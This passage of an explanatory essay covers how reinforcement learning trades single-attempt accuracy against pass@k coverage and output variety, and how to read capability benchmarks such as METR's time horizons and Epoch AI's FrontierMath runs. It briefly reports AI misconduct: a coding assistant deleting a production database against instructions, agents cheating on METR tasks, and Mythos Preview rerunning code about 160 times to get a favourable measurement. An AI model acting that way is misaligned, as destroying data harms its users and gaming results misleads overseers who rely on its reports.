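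The harm a failure does also depends on what people allow the model to do. When GPT-3 made mistakes about who had died in a Harry Potter story, the result was a bad story. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. As models become more capable, people give them more consequential work, so the average failure could do more harm even if the mistakes were no more absurd than before.

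## How further training changes the spread

Developers can change the spread of completions without changing a model's size. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several completions of each prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring completions more likely. A completion that someone once had to find among many can then become typical. But because the probabilities of all possible completions add up to 1, making some completions more likely makes others less likely, including some that may have been useful.

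### From a lucky draw to the typical completion

Researchers have studied this most closely on problems with checkable answers, where a completion earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a weight that depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out these weights for a group of *G* attempts of which *m* are correct:

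correct attempt: √((*G* − *m*)/*m*), wrong attempt: −√(*m*/(*G* − *m*))

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight attempts is correct, its weight is 2.65 and each wrong attempt's weight is −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a rare success.

Suppose one round of training made a model's typical completion as good as the best of eight it wrote before, as judged by a perfect checker. A success rate of 10% would rise to 57%, and a second round would raise it to 99.9%. Real training raises the success rate more slowly. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 65.4% with two, using an answer key to pick the correct attempt. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it solved 66.4% with one attempt, about the same as it had with two before training.

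The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, because every reward then equals the average and every weight is zero. For a problem with success rate *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts includes both outcomes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*. With eight attempts, that is 99% when *p* is 50%, 57% when it is 10%, 8% when it is 1%, and under 1% when it is 0.1%. Training therefore most readily improves performance on problems the model can already solve fairly often.

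This also explains how useful completions can disappear. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 9% of attempts and by method B in 1%. Method A appears in 53% of groups of eight and method B in 8%, so training reinforces A much more often, and B becomes rarer still in later groups. The reward is the same whether the model mixes the methods or always uses A, so it does nothing to preserve B. Losing B does no harm on this problem, but because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, B may also become rarer on problems where it is the only method that works.

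In the table's invented example, training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% and lowers it on the other from 1% to 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage before training | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 55% |

The further-trained model is far better for someone who samples one completion, but the model from before that training is better for someone who can sample a hundred and use a reliable checker to pick the best.

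### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The tests included six sets of mathematics problems, among them GSM8K and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 95%, with no worked examples in the prompts and a limit of 16,384 tokens. They drew 128 completions per problem on most sets and 1,024 on the hardest.

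With one attempt, the trained models were ahead, but the base models caught up and then overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming problems and problems with diagrams, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

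Longer training widened the trade-off. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on problems held out from its training:

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps greatly raised the single-attempt score, with almost no loss at 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by about 3 points but lowered the score at 256 attempts by more than 4.

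Yue and colleagues' summary, that base models consistently win at large *k*, somewhat overstates their own results. Trained models clearly do worse than the base model on some problem sets and after long training, but not in every case. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms, all six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model on the MATH500 problem set at 256 attempts, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. On the held-out problems in the table above, three of the six were level with the base model or marginally ahead.

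After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had low but nonzero rates, and more were never solved. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions high probabilities, which suggests it could easily have written them itself, but this check covered only two problems.

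Lower randomness explains only part of the loss in coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as uncertain as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Checking the reasoning behind rare successes

A base model given a thousand attempts could reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning. For each model, they took the GSM8K problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and read every completion with the right answer. The base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one completion with correct reasoning. The trained model also had 25, of which 23 had at least one.

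They repeated the check on AIME after removing problems whose answers a model could sometimes guess without working. The base model solved seven of the remaining problems only rarely. One was too ambiguous to judge, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The trained model had sound solutions to four of six. These numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that luck explains most of the base model's rare successes.

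Yue and colleagues acknowledge that sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, but the base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to run in practice.

They found that one kind of further training, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did not narrow coverage. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. The narrowing therefore seems to come from training a model only on its own successes, not from further training in general.

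### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that counting only final answers overstates the base model's reasoning ability. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and confirmed that the base model catches up when only the answer counts. They then counted a completion as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

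They also offer a reason why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share *c* of completions contain sound reasoning. The average reward is then *c*α + (1 − *c*)β. Completions with sound reasoning score (1 − *c*)(α − β) above this on average, and the others score *c*(α − β) below it. GRPO will therefore tend to favour sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

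The argument holds on average, but training can still reinforce faulty reasoning. Let α be 90%, β 20% and *c* 10%. Sound completions with the right answer then make up 9% of the total and unsound ones 18%, so two-thirds of the completions that training rewards have faulty reasoning. If a particular shortcut reliably gives the right answer, training will reinforce it as strongly as a proof. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and found that many of their model's correct answers to easy training questions still rested on flawed reasoning late in training.

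The stricter standard can also delay a crossing without preventing it. Suppose a base model gives the right answer in 5% of attempts but reasons soundly in only a tenth of those, so that 0.5% of its attempts are sound solutions. In 128 attempts, it will almost certainly find the right answer but has only a 47% chance of finding a sound solution. In 1,024 attempts, that chance rises to 99%. A gap that remains at 1,024 attempts therefore suggests that, on some problems, the base model reasons soundly to the answer in fewer than about one in a thousand attempts.

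The evidence depends on an automated judge. Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they used a model with 8 billion parameters to check each one several times, and read some of the hardest cases themselves. The trained model kept its lead even when a solution counted only if every check approved it. But the judge can make the same mistake each time, and it might mark a base model's untidy working more harshly. Yue and colleagues used human readers, who are probably more accurate, but covered far fewer problems. Neither study had people check solutions from both kinds of model on a large sample of hard problems.

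### Other tasks and other kinds of training

The result may also depend on the base model's original training data. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 problems in six fields and trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from another field. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predictions of what a program will do rose much only when the training problems came from the same field. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning brings out existing skills in fields that the original data covered heavily, and is more likely to teach new skills in fields that it covered lightly.

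Their coverage results fit that idea. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues, both trained models had higher coverage at large *k* than their base models. Elsewhere, the comparison varied with the task, the size of the model and the sampling settings. Results from a single set of mathematics problems are therefore a poor guide to what reinforcement learning does in general.

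Model size may matter too. Yin, Qu and colleagues (*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, 2025) tested models on questions about gene editing. They found that a trained model with 7 billion parameters stayed ahead of its starting model as attempts increased, while one with 1.5 billion was overtaken. This is weak evidence, because each question had five options and guessing would succeed given many attempts. The starting models had also already been instruction-tuned.

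The effect of much longer training is less clear. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that long and carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Wen and colleagues say the same study found new patterns of reasoning but also reported a loss of coverage. In Yue and colleagues' runs, coverage fell as training went on, but the runs were short and limited to mathematics.

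Cai and colleagues tried to fix groups in which every attempt fails. Before each of three rounds of training, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the model learned from them before ordinary reinforcement learning began. Across five models and three sets of problems, coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with results ranging from a gain of 24 points for one model on one set to a loss of 18 for another.

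The starting models failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts. After further training, the models solved 226 of these. Some of this gain is probably chance, because a model can fail 256 times at a problem that it solves in 1% of attempts, and a new batch of attempts from the unchanged models would also have solved some of the 538. The net change, from 538 unsolved problems to 350, is a fairer measure and is still large.

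Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish answers in the right format and within the length limit. In this study, Qwen3-8B solved only 20% of MATH500 with one attempt before training, whereas Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured 76% for the base version of that model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. The low starting score suggests that many answers were cut off at the length limit or came in the wrong format. Because a teacher supplied new solutions, the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that distillation extends coverage.

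The two sides therefore disagree more about what to count than about the curves. Yue and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts reaches the right answer, and by that measure the trained models lose ground on several sets of mathematics problems. Wen and colleagues also require the reasoning in that attempt to be sound, and the trained model then keeps its lead on AIME. It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning without a teacher can make a model solve problems that were previously out of practical reach, or mostly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The zebra puzzles are some evidence that it can make new problems solvable. All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the leading commercial models, which are larger and have had much more training.

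### Loss of variety in open-ended writing

For poems and ideas, further training usually rewards what people prefer rather than what a checker accepts. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four further-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One test collected 1,500 answers from each model to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. All the further-trained versions favoured 7 much more strongly, and Llama's official chat version gave it most of the time.

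A predictable player is easier to beat in a game such as rock paper scissors. West and Potts had the models play an opponent that could see the probabilities of their next move. Per hundred rounds, the larger base model lost 15 more than it won, and its official chat version lost 50 more than it won.

They also ran four poetry contests, each on a topic such as coffee or sleep. Each contest had five poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model and five from each of two trained versions, and people compared them in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, which would happen about once in 81 tries if every poem were equally likely to win. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and readers liked its typical poem less than the others'. Readers' preferences correlated with pleasantness and had almost no relation to originality, so training on preferences should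 produce pleasant poems that resemble one another. The contests were small, but they suggest that a base model is better for someone willing to read many poems to find a surprising one, and a trained model for someone who wants one agreeable poem.

*Artificial Hivemind* measured how similar the outputs of many current models are. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The study scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

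These figures make the answers seem more uniform than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs scoring above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

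Nobody has yet collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether people would be more varied. They might also compare time to a river, since the metaphor is ancient. *Artificial Hivemind* also doesn't compare models before and after training, so the evidence that training causes the sameness comes from work like West and Potts's.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. When they asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. If a single model used a river at that rate, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten answers didn't. But it would take 69 answers to have an even chance of seeing an idea that appears 1% of the time. Drawing more completions from a trained model still produces other ideas, but many of the extra completions repeat the first one, so a user who wants variety may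 do better to change the request.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with five rewordings, such as telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied by most of their measures. The most effective wordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

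Asking for several answers at once can also make them more varied. When West and Potts requested ten random numbers in one completion, the trained models spread their choices much more evenly, and three of the four larger ones came closer to equal frequencies than the base model did. However, the trained models avoided repeats, which a random sequence would contain. They could still produce numbers other than their usual choices, and were more likely to do so when their earlier answers were in the context.

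### Sampling more effectively from a base model

Instead of training a model further, one can sample differently from the base version. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescale the results to add up to 1. This makes texts that were already likely much likelier. They report that a single completion drawn this way can match and sometimes beat one from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

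Karan and Du's method differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The model gives the first opening 60%, split equally among ten continuations, so each complete text has a probability of 6%. The second opening has 40% and only one continuation. If the probability of each complete text is raised to the power α = 4 and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, the text with the second opening gets 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.06⁴), or 99.5%. Sharpening only the first token by the same power would favour the first opening, with 84%. The method can therefore avoid a likely opening whose probability is spread over many continuations.

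No one can list every possible text to calculate these probabilities, so the method revises a draft step by step. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) describes each step as cutting the draft at some position, keeping what comes before, writing a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the result by a rule that favours likelier texts. Karan and Du choose the cut at random, while that paper's later version cuts where the model was most uncertain about the next token. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) similarly saves computation by skipping stretches where the model's uncertainty was low.

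Zhang and colleagues compared Karan and Du's method with reinforcement learning and got less encouraging results. On MATH-500, the method raised the single-attempt accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but the models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 8 to 12 points higher still. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. It also didn't widen the range of problems solved. With eight attempts per problem, one model solved 400 of the 500 MATH-500 problems with this method and 408 with ordinary sampling. This is to be expected, because the method favours completions that already had a high probability under the model. Its advantage over training is that it leaves the base model unchanged, so the user can return to ordinary sampling at any time.

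Zhang and colleagues had more success by combining a base model with its trained version. Their decoder samples from the base model but takes the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models rank different tokens first, which happened at about 4% of positions. With one attempt per problem, the base model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%.

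Much of the gain from training depends on a small number of choices, and using the trained model only for those choices loses less variety elsewhere. For example, the trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Combining the models this way is mainly useful for research, because both have to run at every token.

### Training a model to repeat itself less

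Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, train a model to give more varied solutions to programming problems. They ask it to solve a problem, then show it that solution and ask for a different one, and continue until they have five. Without checking whether the solutions are correct, they then train the model on each one as if it were the answer to the original request alone. The model learns to produce from a plain prompt the variety that it could previously produce only when it saw its earlier attempts.

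They tested a small instruction-following model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on three sets of programming problems.

| Set of problems | 1 attempt, before → after | 100 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% → 73.5% | 85.1% → 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% → 64.8% | 74.9% → 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 50.7% → 63.2% |

Coverage at 100 attempts rose by 10.8 to 12.5 points, and the new model overtook the original after two or three attempts. Training on five solutions the model had written independently changed coverage by between −3.4 and +1.8 points, so the gain came from asking for something different each time. When Fithian and colleagues trained on half the problems and tested on the other half, the gain was about as large or larger on DS-1000 and MBPP+, and about 7 points on HumanEval+. Of 600 problems that the original model had failed in all 200 attempts, the new model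 solved 244. The original solved 37 that the new one did not.

The training made the typical completion worse, especially on DS-1000, where single-attempt accuracy fell by more than 6 points. Someone who runs one program and has no tests would be better off with the original model. Raising the original model's temperature provides some of the benefit without any training. At a temperature of 2.6, it reached 91.0% on HumanEval+ with 100 attempts, a gain more than half as large as the one from training. Its correct programs were still less varied in structure than the new model's, and its coverage fell steeply as the temperature approached 3.

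## Deciding what a many-sample result says about a model's ability

Fithian, Skobelev and Han devised training that made a model perform worse when given one attempt but better when given a hundred. Whether the model became more able depends on what "able" means. People use the word for at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can produce this at all | Pass@*k*, with *k* stated, on tasks where guessing rarely works |
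| The model does so reliably | The chance that all *k* attempts succeed |
| A user without expertise can get it | How often the answer that such a user ends up with is correct |
| Model A is more able than model B | The same measure for both, on the same problems and at similar cost |

### One success or eight

Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of its attempts at a task, and we let it try eight times. The probability that all eight attempts fail is 0.1^8, or one in a hundred million, so at least one success is virtually certain. The probability that all eight succeed is 0.9^8, or only 43%. Pass@8, the probability of at least one success in eight attempts, is the right measure for judging whether the model can do the task at all. But for someone who plans to give it eight such jobs and use the results unchecked, the 43% is the relevant figure. The model would need a success rate of 99.4% to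 have a 95% chance of succeeding at all eight.

An evaluator can estimate the chance that all *k* attempts succeed in much the same way as pass@*k*. If *c* of *n* completions are correct, the share of groups of *k* that contain only correct ones is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If 18 of 20 completions are correct, the estimated chance that eight attempts all succeed is 35%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, but that shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average, for the same reason that the simple formula for pass@*k* gives estimates that are too low.

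An average over many tasks can hide the difference between the two measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares GPT-5, using an assumed 50% success rate for the tasks with mixed results, to a model that has a 50% chance of success on every task.

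| Success rates, averaging 50% | At least one of six succeeds | All six succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 98% | 2% |
| 100%, 50% and 0%, on a third of the tasks each | 66% | 34% |

A user who knows which third of the tasks one model does reliably can safely give it those tasks. Nobody can do that with the other model, although its average is the same.

On very long tasks, a model that succeeds once can still fail often. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

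A claim that a model solves a task "reliably" should also state the number of attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, six successes in a row are compatible with a success rate as low as 61%, and ten in a row with one as low as 74%. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for that model in April 2026, the model solved all 35 challenges in a set of security puzzles in all ten trials. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and risks.) With 350 successes and no failures, the model's average failure rate on this set is probably below 1%. It could still fail about 25% of the time on any one of the puzzles, if it almost never failed on the others.

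### What an ordinary user gets

The public may not get a model's best work, even when the model is very reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's highest cybersecurity scores without the safeguards that ordinary users face, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out. Such scores are good evidence of what the model can do, but they don't reliably show what ordinary users will get from the product.

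The product can also combine more than one model. In 20.9% of Claude Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the trial set off a safety refusal and the older Opus 4.8 took over, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Users would get that combination, so the combined score is the fairer one to quote to them.

The most direct test would be to give the actual product to people without expertise, let them try as often as they normally would, and count how often they finish with a correct answer. People who can't tell good answers from bad should succeed about as often as the model does on a single attempt.

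### Comparing two models

When model A does better than model B at every number of attempts, the comparison is easy. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, noze gives these figures:

| | First attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

Astra solved more tasks with one attempt than Sol did with four. If each of Sol's attempts had a 55.9% chance of success on every task, it would have solved 96% of the tasks within four attempts, so most of its failures must have been on tasks that it rarely or never solves.

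When the curves cross, as they did for many base models and their trained versions, a claim that one model is better needs to include the number of attempts. Small differences may also be noise. FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems on the hardest level in each of two runs, but only eight different problems in total, so it solved just four both times. The runs used different software, so not all of the difference was chance. Still, if a third of the problems a model solves can change between runs, a lead of one or two problems over another model is weak evidence of greater ability.

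The settings also need to match. Digital Applied notes that in its June card, Anthropic averaged its own models' scores over five trials at the highest effort setting, but took competitors' scores from those companies' own cards. Each company may have tuned its software and prompts for its own model, which makes a narrow win hard to interpret.

When evidence is limited, a comparison can be narrowed to what the evidence supports. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgement mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text. METR did not make a claim about ability in general, which would have needed more evidence.

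### When the prompt doesn't ask for the skill

A long run of failures puts an upper bound on the success rate only for the prompt used, and that prompt may not call for the skill. nost thought this made prompting a bad way to measure ability. An experimenter who wants to find out whether a mouse can learn a maze puts food at the end, so that the mouse has a reason to use whatever ability it has. A prompt gave GPT-3 no comparable reason, because its training had rewarded only accurate predictions of how a text would continue.

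According to nost, prompting understates what a model can do but can also exaggerate how much ability improves with size. Larger models are better at inferring which task the prompt's author intended, so part of their improvement may come from better inference rather than from greater skill at the task.

nost's remedy was to test by training, under the name "ecological evaluation". One can train the model on examples of the task with correct answers (fine-tuning), or make it part of a system that earns a reward for succeeding. Either way the training signal makes clear what counts as success, so nobody has to find the right words.

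The main evidence was a comparison between GPT-3 and BERT-Large, a language model about 500 times smaller. The paper introducing GPT-3 tested it mostly with 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, and compared it with a BERT-Large fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The two did about equally well on most tasks. To nost, this meant either that GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts revealed or that a 500-fold increase in size had added hardly any ability, and prompting alone could not settle which.

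The comparison was slightly uneven because BERT-Large usually trained on more examples than GPT-3 saw, though sometimes on only a few hundred. nost withdrew part of the argument four months later. The original draft had said that no one knew what GPT models could do under such a test, but a March 2021 paper had already described a training method that made them competitive with BERT models of similar size. nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

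### Does the training add the skill?

Training a model to test whether it has a skill may teach it that skill, so success after training doesn't prove the model had the skill before. A stricter test would freeze the model's parameters and train only a small component on top.

nost doubted that this mattered much, because researchers had got the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the bias terms. These are constants that a network adds at each layer, and changing them mostly strengthens or weakens patterns that the network can already recognise. This is a reasonable argument for broad skills such as understanding a sentence. It is weaker for narrow ones, since a few hundred examples can teach a model the format of a test or a shortcut that happens to work on it.

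Some of the 2025 and 2026 experiments on further training can be read as tests of the same question. In the most convincing one, Fithian, Skobelev and Han trained a model only on its own unchecked programs, and it then solved many problems that it had always failed before. A few of those successes may be luck, but the training contained no solutions from outside, so most of the necessary skill must have been in the model already. Zhang and colleagues got a gain by making a base model begin with "Alright", which supports the same conclusion because one word can't add much mathematical knowledge.

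The gains Cai and colleagues reported are harder to interpret because some of the skill may have come from the teacher model's worked solutions. Training can also hide a skill, as it seems to have done in the runs by Yue and colleagues, so a model's failure after training doesn't prove that it lacks the skill either.

An evaluator who wants to know whether training added a skill can vary the number of training examples. If ten examples work nearly as well as a thousand, and the improvement carries over to problems of a different form, the model probably already had the skill and used the examples to identify the task. If success rises steadily with the number of examples and stays confined to similar problems, the model is probably learning the task. The distinction may not matter much when assessing danger, since an attacker who can fine-tune the model gets the skill either way.

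### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on it six times, and fits a curve to the results. In its usual form, with *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one-half.

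The curve describes single attempts, so the horizon doesn't measure what a model can do once in a hundred tries or what it can do every time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, because it says that would take many more tasks, the tasks would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Before the main test, METR tries the model on a separate small set of tasks so that it can choose software that suits the model and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability.

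Reviewers also check for false successes, which matters because agents sometimes cheat. On tasks longer than eight hours, they rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new task set contains much longer tasks than the old one, and most of its human completion times are estimates. The report also included a few tasks that need judgement, such as designing a test that METR could use. Staff scored the designs and found none good enough.

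The growth rate of models' time horizons seems more certain than the length of any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had also introduced a kind of selection by averaging only the times of people who finished. Accounting for the failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

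Ratios between horizons also need careful interpretation. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) warned in January that the error bars had typically been a factor of two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

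A horizon is also specific to one kind of work. The same note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a good reason not to apply a horizon from tidy, checkable tasks to ordinary office work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the tasks were different and Naam's method involves some guesswork.

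### Epoch AI's 32 runs

For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems 32 times to see what was within the model's reach. The answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very unlikely. The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's counts, shows the number of additional attempts per additional problem solved.

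| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share | Additional attempts per newly solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | 3 |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 18 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 45 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 129 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 331 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1,160 |

Epoch AI recommended the 29% figure to anyone who wanted to use GPT-5. It thought the 46% figure was a better guide to the near future, because if a model solves a problem once, its successor will probably solve it more reliably. It guessed from the shrinking gains that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, however many times it was run.

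As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and all thousand failed. This rules out a large number of problems that the model solves one time in fifty, but not problems that it solves more rarely. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve such a problem one time in 1,024 and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of a success. If all ten problems had been like that, there would still have been a 38% chance that all thousand attempts failed.

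Combining these runs with others from several models raised the total solved to 165 problems, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 that no other system had. A model with a search engine can therefore solve problems that the same kind of model can't solve alone. Epoch AI estimated that all the models together could solve at most about 70% of the problems.

That ceiling now looks doubtful. Epoch AI had assumed that at most 10% of the problems contained errors, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of them. GPT-5 may have seemed unable to solve some of the problems only because the recorded answers were wrong.

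### Averages and lucky measurements

Developers usually repeat a test to get a steadier average, not to find the best attempt. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training method, reports "mean@16" scores for contest mathematics. This is the average accuracy over 16 answers to each problem, so it estimates the success rate of one attempt. Readers can confuse it with pass@16, which would be higher unless the 16 answers to each problem were all correct or all wrong.

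The best attempt matters more in risk assessments. OpenAI (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. An attacker using such a model can try many times and usually sees at once whether a break-in has worked, so pass@*k* at a large *k* reflects the danger better than an average does.

Repeating a measurement and keeping the best result can also suggest an improvement where there is none. *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that during one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview ran identical code about 160 times in search of a favourable result. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the best of 160 will be about 2.7 standard deviations better than the average. Running the chosen version again would show that the improvement isn't real, because the second measurement would fall back to the average.

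### Cost

Each additional attempt costs something to generate and something to check. If an attempt costs *g*, a check costs *v* and the success rate is *p*, the average cost of one good completion, with a checker that makes no mistakes, is

(*g* + *v*) / *p*

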